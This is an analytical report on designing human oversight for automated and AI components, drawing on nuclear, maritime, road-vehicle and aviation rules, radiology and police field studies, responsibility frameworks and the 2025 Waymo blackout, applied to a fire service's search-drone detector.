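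After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required each plant to have a shift technical adviser, with a background in engineering or science and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. The adviser checks whether the crew's explanation fits all the readings and advises the shift supervisor, but does not operate the controls. In 1985 the NRC allowed plants to let a senior operator also serve as the adviser, which saves a salary but gives up some of the independence that made the adviser useful.

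Nuclear regulators have neither ruled out trained models in control functions nor written specific rules for them. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint paper published in September 2024, the Canadian, British and US regulators ask developers to consider both how much autonomy an AI system has and what would happen if it failed. The paper is not binding, so anyone who proposes a trained model for reactor control must still meet requirements written for conventional equipment. The US requirements may soon change, because an executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations.

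### Ships with nobody on board

Shipping has the most detailed recent text, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. IMO, the United Nations' shipping agency, adopted it in May 2026 for cargo ships that perform some functions autonomously or under remote control. IMO invites governments to apply the code from 1 July 2026 but doesn't oblige them to. Its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* gives 2030 as the target for adopting a mandatory version and 2032 for its entry into force. Several delegations considered this unrealistic and suggested 2036. In the meantime, governments are supposed to collect experience with the voluntary code, but the committee ran out of time to work out how and postponed the discussion to its December session.

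Under the code, every ship has a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. The master may work ashore in a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. A new master should have enough time to understand the situation before taking over. Only one place may control the ship at a time, and displays on the ship and ashore must show which.

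Under the code, remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those required by the international convention on seafarers' training, plus training in remote operation. But another paragraph says only that governments "may" consider the convention's standards for jobs in a remote centre, and the committee left binding training standards for later. Some evidence supports the case for experience at sea. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which experienced operators did better at monitoring ships remotely. The review covers only 12 articles, picked from an older collection by searching for the word "oversight".

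One provision allows governments to count work in a remote centre as time at sea when an operator renews a certificate. An operator could then supervise ships for many years without going to sea again, and Bainbridge's argument about fading skills would apply to them.

The code specifies more exactly than most rules what must happen when something goes wrong. If a ship leaves its operational envelope, the code's term for its operating limits, it must alert the crew or remote operators and enter a fallback state that its designers defined and assessed beforehand. A ship may need several fallback states, because stopping might be safe in open water but dangerous in a busy channel, where the ship may have to anchor. If no fallback state is enough, a contingency plan applies. The control for overriding automatic navigation must be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides,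 so that one fault does not disable both.

The government whose flag the ship flies, or an organisation it recognises, inspects the ship and issues its certificate. A remote centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, and inspectors return every year. If the centre takes on a second ship, the government may have to review the assumptions behind the first approval. The ship's systems must also keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct what the automation and the operators did. An emergency service could adopt all of this for drones with little change.

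Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues from a draft of the code that its requirement for human oversight seems to contradict its definition of "autonomous" as working without human intervention. The contradiction is smaller in the adopted text, where "autonomous" describes equipment that can determine its own actions under specified conditions, which leaves room for a human on the loop.

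Under the code, crew and remote operators should always be "able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. The code also calls for "ample time" for them to understand the situation, without giving a number. They may have enough time when a ship needs several minutes to pass a hazard, but nobody can guarantee a riskless takeover in every situation. A designer who treats this expectation as a description of what operators will do, rather than as a goal, will rely on them too heavily.

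### Driverless vehicles on the road

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving created the role of technical supervisor for vehicles that drive without anyone at the wheel. The supervisor must be able to switch off the driving function remotely and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes when it is stuck. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, since the vehicle sends an alert when it needs help. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stop in a safe place. It must also stop in a safe place if the radio link fails. Under a 2022 ordinance, supervisors need a technical degree or a technician's qualification, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. Federal authorities approve the vehicle, and the German states approve the area where it operates.

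The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed organisation, the operator, responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys without a "user-in-charge", meaning a person in the vehicle who could take over. The Act leaves most details to regulations, including the qualifications of the operator's staff. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole Act into effect, including the permanent licensing scheme, in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

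The German design, in which the vehicle stops first and a person helps afterwards, fits research on takeovers. Saghafian and colleagues cite about 27 seconds for a person to recover from another task before taking control of an automated vehicle. A car travelling at 13 metres per second covers about 350 metres in that time. Remote help is therefore mainly useful once the vehicle has stopped, for instance to get it past a badly parked van.

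| System | Who watches | Who may stop or override it | Qualification | Who checks them | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Two pilots; a controller watches the traffic | The pilots, with the captain deciding | Licence, type qualification, regular tests | Examiners and aviation authority | The other pilot takes control |
| US reactor | Licensed operators and a technical adviser | Licensed operators | Plant-specific licence, yearly test | NRC examiners and inspectors | Protection system shuts it down |
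| Ship under the IMO code | Crew or remote operators | Master, crew or remote operators | Seafarer's standard plus remote training | Flag state | Predefined fallback state |
| Driverless vehicle, Germany | Technical supervisor, on request | Technical supervisor | Technical qualification, manufacturer's training, driving licence | Federal and state authorities | Vehicle stops in a safe place |
| Driverless vehicle, UK | Licensed operator | Licensed operator | Left to regulations | Licensing authority | Left to regulations |

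In most of these models, the fallback works without the person who failed to respond. Airliners are the exception because they cannot stop in mid-air. They need a second pilot to take over, which explains why EASA is so cautious about allowing only one.

### Authority that moves to whoever knows most

Legal roles show who is formally in charge. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied how organisations that run dangerous operations work in practice. They observed US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which had far fewer serious accidents than seemed likely, and called them high-reliability organisations.

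One of their main findings was that authority on a carrier shifted with the pace of operations. In quiet periods the crew worked in a strict hierarchy. When many aircraft were landing and taking off, the people with the relevant skill made the decisions, whatever their rank, until the pressure eased. For certain emergencies, the crew had rehearsed roles assigned in advance. Even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger. The psychologist Karl Weick later worked with Roberts on how carrier crews coordinate. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned these ideas into a list of habits, including paying close attention to small failures and deferring to expertise.

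This is compatible with the shipping code's requirement for one master at a time, because the junior sailor can stop operations but cannot launch an aircraft. An organisation can let many people stop an operation and only one person command it, as long as stopping is safe. For a drone over a hillside, stopping usually means hovering or flying home. But if the drone is lowering a float to someone in a river, stopping may be the most dangerous choice, so a general right to stop needs exceptions that everyone has practised.

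In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however well it is organised. A system is complex when its parts can interact in ways that nobody expects or can immediately understand, and tightly coupled when a disturbance spreads quickly and leaves little slack to recover. Complexity requires decentralised authority, because only the people on the spot can work out what is happening, but tight coupling requires central control and exact procedures, because there is no time to work things out. Perrow argued that an organisation cannot do both at once. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

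Weick argued that an organisation can centralise its assumptions and decentralise its decisions. People with the same training and priorities can then act separately but consistently. This plausibly describes an experienced carrier crew, but the argument is weaker for people from different organisations who meet for the first time during an emergency.

### Testing the two theories on a collision

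In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories by examining how the US military handled nuclear weapons. He found a series of dangerous near misses, some of which safety devices had helped to cause. Organisations often failed to learn from them because people had reasons to hide or play down what had happened. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better, even though no weapon had ever exploded by accident, which had looked like strong evidence for high reliability.

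Sagan studied a secretive organisation, where learning may be unusually hard. Civil aviation, where the Überlingen collision happened, is a better test of the high-reliability view because it investigates accidents openly and because air traffic control was one of the Berkeley group's own examples.

On the night of 1 July 2002, one controller in Zurich was working at two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the system that warns controllers of conflicts. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw two aircraft converging but could not reach him by phone. Less than a minute before the collision, the Zurich controller noticed the danger and told the crew of one aircraft, a Russian airliner, to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance devices directed the Russian crew to climb and the crew of the other, a cargo aircraft,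 to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction while the cargo crew followed its device, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Perrow's theory explains much of this. The controller and the devices were separate safeguards, and either alone might have prevented the collision, but together they gave opposite orders. The coupling was so tight that nobody had time to resolve the contradiction. A defender of high-reliability theory could reply that Zurich wasn't behaving like a high-reliability organisation that night, because it had given up its second controller and the people in Karlsruhe who understood the danger had no way to act on it. That is true, but if every accident proves that the organisation was not highly reliable, no accident can count against the theory. No safe period can count against Perrow's theory either, because he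 can say that the accident hasn't happened yet.

The evidence on learning favours Sagan. Seventeen months earlier, two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other after a similar conflict between a controller and the devices, yet the international rules still didn't make clear enough which one a crew should follow. But the eventual remedy was a simple order of priority, which removed a dangerous interaction without adding equipment. Some complexity is therefore a design choice, and a fire service can look for it before an accident. It could start by asking what a crew should do when the drone's detector reports a person in one gully and the search leader sends the crew to another.

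### What carries over to trained components

Whatever kind of machine people are overseeing, it helps to know who is in command, to let others stop the system where stopping is safe, and to keep the override separate from what it overrides. The nuclear technical adviser may be even more valuable for AI components, because a trained model can be wrong without anything breaking. On a large search, an adviser who is not flying the drone or directing the crews could ask whether the empty map fits everything else they know about the missing walker.

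Other features work because conventional machines are predictable. A pilot qualifies for an aircraft type on the assumption that the aircraft will behave next month much as it does today. Retraining a detector can change which people it misses without changing how the overseer's screen looks, so her experience with the old version may mislead her about the new one. The shipping code requires a review of a ship's operating concept when its software changes, and additional inspections after major modifications. When a trained model changes, the overseer should also receive new training. The model's performance can also fall when nobody has changed it, for instance when the landscape looks different in winter. Annual inspections could miss this, so EASA wants authorities to ask how operators detect changes in the data and declining performance after deployment.

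Simulator training is similarly limited, because instructors can rehearse an engine fire knowing what one looks like, but they know much less about how a detector will fail. They therefore need a growing collection of its real errors. Deferring to experts is harder for the same reason. A carrier crew learns from thousands of landings with equipment that behaves consistently, whereas an experienced mountain rescuer knows where lost people go but not what will cause the model to make errors.

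Under the shipping code, an autonomous system should detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for. Instruments can measure wind speed and wave height, but no such instrument measures whether a scene is unfamiliar to a detector, and the detector can be wrong with complete confidence. The rule that pilots follow the collision-avoidance device over the controller also depends on the device's fixed, extensively tested logic. A fire service should not give a trained detector the same priority over a search leader without comparable evidence.

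Most of these fallbacks also start with a signal, such as a pilot not answering, a pressure crossing a limit, a ship leaving its operating envelope or a car reporting that it is stuck. When the detector misses a walker, there is no signal, so a fallback that depends on one would not help him. The fire service needs either someone to look at the raw thermal video or a second search of the same ground without the detector.

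## Who holds authority and who answers for the outcome

An overseer who watches the raw thermal video can influence a search without being in charge of it. The search leader decides when to close a sector, but relies on what the overseer passes on, and the overseer relies partly on the detector. If the walker turns out to be lying in a closed sector, people will hold the leader to account, even though the overseer, or whoever set the detector's sensitivity months earlier, may have made the decisive mistake. Field studies of organisations that adopted AI tools suggest that the named decision-maker and the person who shapes the decision can become different people without anyone planning it.

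### Radiologists and their AI tools

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, compared three departments of a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they observed radiologists for more than 500 hours and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. Forty radiologists took part. One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another looked for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third estimated children's bone age from X-rays of the hand.

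Formal authority was the same in all three. The radiologist formed a judgement, looked at the AI tool's result, and then wrote the final report. The tools' results came with no explanation, and in most of the cases the researchers observed, they differed from the radiologist's first judgement.

Only the lung radiologists regularly took the tool's result into account. When it circled a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One radiologist who faced three unexpected circles rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Lebovitz and colleagues call these habits "AI interrogation practices". They let the radiologist test the tool's result against other evidence, though they don't reveal how the tool reached it.

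The breast radiologists had little time for this. Each evaluated over 100 patients a day, at less than three minutes per case, and they mostly dismissed the tool's extra marks after a brief look. The bone-age radiologists had only a single X-ray and a textbook with one standard image for each year of age to check the tool against, while the tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. When they disagreed with it, they looked at the same images again and rarely changed their minds.

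Lebovitz and colleagues argue that a person who accepts or ignores a result without relating it to their own reasoning is close to being automated. That fits blind acceptance, but the breast and bone-age radiologists mostly ignored the tool, so they were deciding alone. The danger for a safety-critical organisation is then that it relies on two checks of every case when only one takes place. An overseer who can rewind the thermal video or send the drone lower is in the position of the lung radiologists. If she gets only a still picture with a box on it, she can do little more than look at it again.

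The researchers could not tell whether ignoring the tools harmed patients, because the hospital lacked full feedback on their later outcomes. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back for more images of an area that the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged the area benign. Following the tool might have spared her the extra test, but nobody could be sure without knowing her long-term outcome.

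### Police officers who replaced the predictions

In the Dutch police, influence over where to send patrols moved to intelligence officers, who had never held it before. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) draws on 31 months of fieldwork, starting in October 2016, on a system that predicted where and when crimes such as burglary were likely. The system was trained on three years of crime records and displayed its predictions for the week ahead as coloured squares on a map. Police managers decided where to send patrols but did not want to work with the map themselves, so intelligence officers translated it for them. These officers had previously worked in a low-status back office, searching databases for their colleagues.

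At first the intelligence officers acted as messengers. They copied every prediction into a document, which meant selecting a time slot 168 times for each weekly overview, and the managers found the lists too long to use. The officers then tried to interpret the predictions by asking the data scientists whether last week's crimes counted more than last year's, and asking local police about door locks and street lighting. They still had to guess why a square had turned red. In the end they became curators, choosing what the managers saw and substituting their own judgements for the algorithm's predictions.

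The managers still made the decision, but they based it on material the intelligence officers had selected. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) had already described how these officers came to steer police action. The data scientists also had influence, since they set the thresholds that determined which squares appeared in colour, but an organisation chart would not have shown either group as deciding where the patrols went.

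The officers' local knowledge may well have improved the advice, and the fieldwork does not show that the algorithm would have done better. But a manager who thinks she is following a prediction cannot tell when she is following a colleague's opinion, and nobody can measure the algorithm's accuracy from an edited list. People with this influence may also not feel responsible for it. *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, another qualitative study of the Dutch police, found that the staff who work with its algorithmic systems exercise real discretion and are aware of public values, but use various arguments to play down their responsibility.

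The same change happened in a more orderly way at a shipping-market firm that Tor Grønsund and Margunn Aanestad studied in *Augmenting the Algorithm* (2020). After the firm introduced an algorithm to analyse ships' tracking signals, its staff took on two new kinds of work, which Grønsund and Aanestad call auditing and altering. They checked the algorithm's output against what they knew about the market, and they changed the algorithm when it was wrong. The Dutch intelligence officers could correct only the list that reached the managers, not the predictions behind it.

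### How far the field studies reach

Each of these studies covers a single organisation, and the tools mostly gave advice, so a person always took the last step. The studies show how influence can shift away from the named decision-maker, but not how often it does. They also offer little evidence about components that act by themselves. The shift could be greater with those components, because the people who choose the settings finish their work before the system acts, and nobody edits the output afterwards.

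The observations are also several years old. According to Knowable Magazine, radiologists now work with AI whose performance matches or exceeds their own. Ignoring a tool does more harm when the tool is more accurate, but the added accuracy gives a bone-age radiologist nothing more to check it against. In an editorial summarised by RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar propose clearly separating the work of AI systems from that of radiologists, but this is not an observation of a hospital that has tried it. The separation would make it easier to see who decided what, although somebody would still have to answer for the AI's share of the work.

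### Four kinds of responsibility

Arguments about who that should be often go wrong because "responsible" has several meanings. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, separate four of them, which apply to the search drone as follows:

- *Role responsibility* is a task or duty that belongs to a job. The overseer is responsible for watching the thermal video.
- *Causal responsibility* means having helped to bring something about. A detector that misses the walker is causally responsible for the delay in finding him.
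- *Legal responsibility* means that a court can order someone to pay, punish them or require them to do something. A fire service can be liable for its employee's mistake even if it did not contribute to the mistake itself.
- *Moral responsibility* means deserving praise or blame. It requires a moral agent, so the detector has none.

One person can have some of these without the others. Ryan and colleagues also divide moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to a person who voluntarily did or caused it, and a person is accountable if the people around them hold them to account. A person can therefore face public blame for something that was only partly their doing.

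In their method, the analyst writes each responsibility in the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The analyst draws the actors, their tasks and the things they pass to one another, such as warnings or training data, then goes through every task with a list of prompts, much as in the hazard analysis for the rescue pack. The analyst checks whether nobody has taken the task on, whether two people have taken it on in ways that conflict, and whether it went to the wrong person or to someone with too much else to do. The analyst also checks whether the person responsible could do the task late, incompletely or incorrectly.

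### The crash in Tempe

Ryan and colleagues apply the method to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode hit and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her, but it kept changing how it classified her. Each time, it discarded the information about her path, so it could not predict the collision properly and gave its warning late. The safety driver, who was there to take over in an emergency, was distracted.

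They found seven factors that contributed to the crash. Four concern Uber, which analysed the risks of its experimental system inadequately, deactivated an automated braking system, barely monitored whether its drivers were paying attention, and lacked a safety culture. The other three are weak oversight by regulators, the pedestrian's illegal crossing, and the driver's inattention.

Only the driver's inattention led to a conviction, when she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim without admitting liability, so no court examined Uber's part in the crash. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to find out how civil liability works for such systems.

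The driver had some control over the outcome. Taking over in an emergency was her job, she was trained for it, and she might have prevented the death if she had been watching the road. But she had no control over the late warning or the missing automatic braking, and she had not designed a job that required her to watch for rare hazards over long periods. An earlier warning would have given her more time and might have allowed the car to act by itself. As Ryan and colleagues describe it, other people's shortfalls increased the risk she carried, and she then bore the criminal penalty for a failure that was partly theirs.

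The paper is sometimes too lenient on Uber. It assigns the company moral responsibility for its poor safety culture but only causal responsibility for the weak risk analysis, on the ground that the analysis may not have been voluntary. Staff were under pressure to deliver, and the company discouraged them from raising safety concerns. Those conditions may excuse an engineer, but they hardly excuse the company that created them. The public record names no individuals within Uber, so the method cannot trace responsibility to particular people there. This is an example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of finding a responsible person when many people have each contributed a little.

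The method may be more useful before an accident. Ryan and colleagues also applied it to their own tool for predicting complications in people with type 2 diabetes. As they worked through the method's prompts, they kept proposing remedies for the tool's errors that relied on the clinician, who would have to study its explanations, discuss the result with the patient or fall back on clinical expertise. Each remedy was reasonable, but together they could overload the clinician and lengthen consultations. The tool might then increase the clinician's burden of risk instead of reducing it as intended. The same could easily happen to the drone's overseer, because it is easy to address almost any weakness in a detector by having the overseer check its output. Ryan and colleagues have not yet shown that their method prevents harm in practice, and they say that judgements about moral accountability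 remain subjective.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of someone like the Tempe driver a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on the operators whom the valve light had misled. Ryan and colleagues use a similar term, "liability sink", for an operator who takes the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand.

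Neither term implies that the operator did everything right. The complaint is that blame goes to the people closest to the accident when it should go to those with the most control over what happened. Misplaced blame also makes another accident more likely, because an organisation that has blamed the operator has less reason to repair the warning system.

The argument for continuing to name individuals is that responsibility gives people a reason to act. An overseer who knows that nobody will ask her about a missed walker has less reason to request another pass over a gully at four in the morning. At the US hospital, responsibility gave one radiologist a reason to look closely. She explained that she could not trust the tool that much because "at the end of the day, you're still responsible".

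Some research supports this reply. In a laboratory experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, participants worked with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less prone to automation bias. Jauhiainen (2025), in *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes more broadly that accountability improves how people perform tasks and process information. This bachelor's thesis reviews existing literature, so it adds little evidence of its own.

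The reply holds only where the person can do something about the error. The participants in the experiment had other information to check the aid against. If an overseer's screen shows only the detector's boxes, holding her accountable for missed people cannot improve the search, and it may lead her to hide problems, as Sagan found in the nuclear forces. Ryan and colleagues therefore favour a "just culture", in which people can report incidents without fear of blame. This requires the organisation to ask what a person could have seen and done before judging them, but it does not excuse recklessness.

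Elish's warning and the reply to it are compatible if everyone assigned a duty is given the means to carry it out, and someone more senior is responsible for providing those means. Under that arrangement, the driver in Tempe would have answered for watching the road, and a named manager for whether anyone could be expected to watch it for that long and for what the car would do when the driver's attention lapsed.

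### A role sheet for one AI component

An organisation can record these assignments on a one-page role sheet for each AI component. The drone's role sheet would add to the earlier table, which covers only decisions made during a search, by showing who has authority over the detector itself, including in the months between searches.

| Decision | Who makes it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Set the operating limits | Head of drone operations | Consults the overseers and records which tests support each limit |
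| Stop using the detector | Overseer, pilot or search leader | Needs nobody's permission; the crew continues with the raw video |
| Start using it again | Duty officer who is not running the search | Hears why it was stopped and what has changed since |
| Change the model, its sensitivity or its display | Head of drone operations approves, supplier or technician makes the change | Overseers train on the new version before the next search |
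| Investigate a missed person or a near miss | Officer from outside the drone unit | Has all the recordings and reports to the fire chief |

The sheet should give names and deputies as well as job titles, because searches happen at night and at weekends.

Stopping the detector is usually safe because the drone can keep flying and filming while people watch the video, so three people are allowed to do it without asking. But stopping it also affects ground the drone has already covered. If the overseer stops the detector at 2 a.m. because warm rocks are hiding everything else, the rocks may have been doing so since midnight. The search leader then has to reopen the sectors the crew closed during those two hours.

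The search leader may stop the detector but should not restart it. The search is slower without the detector, so the leader has a strong incentive to believe that the problem has gone. A duty officer at headquarters should decide on the restart, because that officer can ask what has changed without feeling the same pressure. If the officer is asleep or busy with a house fire, the detector stays off, so the fire service should plan for enough staff to continue the search by watching the raw video.

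Changes to the detector's sensitivity need particular care because they look like routine maintenance. A detector scores each warm shape and draws a box only if the score is above a threshold. A technician who raises the threshold to remove false boxes also hides some real people, and nobody on the hillside will know. The data scientists in the Dutch police similarly influenced which squares the intelligence officers saw. The fire service could let the overseer lower the threshold during a search, since that only adds boxes, but require approval to raise it. Lowering the threshold also has a limit, because too many false boxes can make a real one hard to notice.

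The investigator needs to see the detector's original boxes, which of them the overseer dismissed, and what the search leader decided afterwards. If the system saves only the final list, someone investigating a death will have little evidence beyond the leader's decision. The supplier should provide data and explain the model, but it should not run the investigation, because it has a commercial interest in finding that the crew used the detector wrongly.

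A small fire service may have one drone enthusiast who buys the equipment, flies it, oversees the detector and sets its limits. Such a service can't realistically split all five decisions between different people. The restart and the investigation are probably the two most worth moving elsewhere, and a neighbouring fire service could agree to take on both.

The prompts from Ryan and colleagues can also be applied to the sheet. Asking which tasks are missing might reveal that nobody reads the supplier's notices about new versions. Asking about duplication might reveal that the pilot and the overseer each believe the other is watching the battery. A correct sheet can still go out of date, as the Dutch police officers show, since their influence grew without anyone changing their job description. After every few searches, someone should compare the sheet with the recordings. If the overseer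 dismisses most boxes before the leader sees them, she is already deciding where the crews go, and the fire service should openly give her that authority or make sure the leader sees the boxes too.

### When the overseer's targets oppose her duty

The sheet can also reveal a conflict between what someone is allowed to do and what their employer rewards. Suppose the overseer is allowed to ask for a second pass over any sector, but the fire service judges her team by how many sectors it covers in a night. Suppose also that each pass takes 20 minutes, so a six-hour night allows 18 passes. The team covers 18 sectors if she never asks for a second pass, but only 13 or 14 if she asks for one in every third sector.

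The overseer's caution lowers the score that same night, while a missed walker doesn't lower it at all and may go undiscovered for days. Even a careful overseer can be influenced by this when she sees a doubtful patch of heat and remembers last month's meeting about slow teams. The hiring manager described by Sterz and colleagues faced the same kind of conflict. If she doesn't ask for another pass and the search fails, the role sheet will show that the overseer had the authority to ask and didn't use it. Without the target listed beside it, the sheet would help turn her into a moral crumple zone.

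The fire service cannot simply drop the target, because speed matters for the walker too. He may be lying in a sector nobody has reached yet, and each repeat pass elsewhere delays the search there. Ryan and colleagues cite Thompson's proposal that organisations assign conflicting responsibilities to different bodies. Here the search leader could answer for how much ground the team covers, and the overseer for how well it searches that ground. This only works if someone other than the leader writes the overseer's appraisal. It should depend on whether her requests made sense given what she could see at the time, even if nobody was found.

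The leader and the overseer will still disagree during a search, but they shouldn't have to settle the trade-off between speed and thoroughness on the spot. The fire chief can set aside some passes in advance, for example 4 of the 18, for the overseer to use without giving reasons. Any further pass would need the leader's agreement. If the chief decides the service can spare none, the sheet should state that the overseer may not order a second pass and name the chief as the person who answers for that limit.

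## How many overseers a fleet needs

An overseer who is allowed to order a second pass also needs time to decide whether to order one. Suppose she oversees six drones, each of which sends her a doubtful image every half hour. At a minute per image, she is busy for 12 minutes an hour. After sunrise, the rocks warm up and all six detectors start marking them. If each drone now sends an image every five minutes, she has 72 minutes of work an hour, which is too much for one overseer.

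Average workload is misleading because it hides this kind of peak. People with unrelated problems tend to call at different times, so a large call centre needs only a fairly small reserve of staff. But machines that share software and surroundings tend to need help at the same time, and adding more of them raises the peak without making it less frequent.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some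 waited for answers on streets that were already jammed.

The software could evidently handle most of these junctions. The bottleneck was a safety measure that Waymo had introduced "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars. The measure had worked in smaller outages.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The 1,500 figure may count some cars more than once, because Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* put Waymo's entire fleet, across five metropolitan areas, at just over 2,500.

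Phone calls to Waymo also backed up. City dispatchers called its hotline for emergency responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to testimony in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Dispatchers knew which streets ambulances needed, but while on hold they couldn't tell Waymo which cars to move first. Waymo eventually suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

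Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reported that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. That may have happened in places, but cars without a connection couldn't have sent the surge of requests that Waymo describes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested, while labelling it speculation, that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. He noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others, and a blocked car can't move even if a worker answers it first.

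Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed. According to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026), a Waymo lawyer told California's utilities regulator that the number of cars stalled by confirmation delays was a trade secret. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the company also declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car.

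### What Waymo changed

Waymo began giving its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. By the time of the hearing, it had also given its hotline staff more training and created a system for ranking problems by urgency. It promised to keep a line open to the city during large events.

City officials were still unhappy that police and firefighters had to move stranded cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, called the responders "a default roadside assistance", as quoted in Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo replied that responders had asked to be able to move its cars and that it did not want them doing so to become the default.

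The day before the hearing, a police officer in Austin, Texas, had to move a stopped Waymo while responding to a mass shooting. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), he got in after about 30 seconds, took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving with Waymo's help, and drove the car into a garage. Waymo said the episode took under three minutes. That is quick for a vehicle recovery, but it took an officer away from a shooting, and one officer could not do the same for dozens of cars.

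Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. The mayor then asked California for rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*, 2026). An update for dark traffic signals may not help with holiday crowds, so an operator that fixes only the last cause will still be short of staff when a new one appears.

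### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 cars per agent. Agents answer requests from cars instead of watching particular ones. An available agent responds, usually within seconds, and then takes a request from another car.

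The 70 include a specialist team for collisions and dealings with the police. Waymo also matches each request with an agent certified for that type of request, so probably fewer than 70 can answer any one type.

By October 2026 the fleet had reached 4,000 cars, and Waymo planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Ramirez in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because better software has reduced requests per mile. That would justify fewer agents on an ordinary day, but it doesn't show that requests will also fall during the next blackout. If the company cuts staff in line with average requests, each improvement in the software could leave it with a smaller reserve for emergencies.

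### Giving advice or taking the wheel

The time each request takes depends partly on what the agent is allowed to do. Waymo's agents only advise. They might answer a question about the scene or suggest a path round an obstacle, and the car can reject the suggestion. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February the company had never used it outside training.

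Aurora lets overseers only advise its driverless trucks. If no overseer answers, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of seven company letters to US Senator Edward Markey.

Tesla's letter, which the senator's office published with Interiano's, describes a wider power. As a last resort, a Tesla operator may take direct control of a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. The operator can then clear a road without waiting for a police officer or recovery crew, or move the car when the automated system can't find a way forward.

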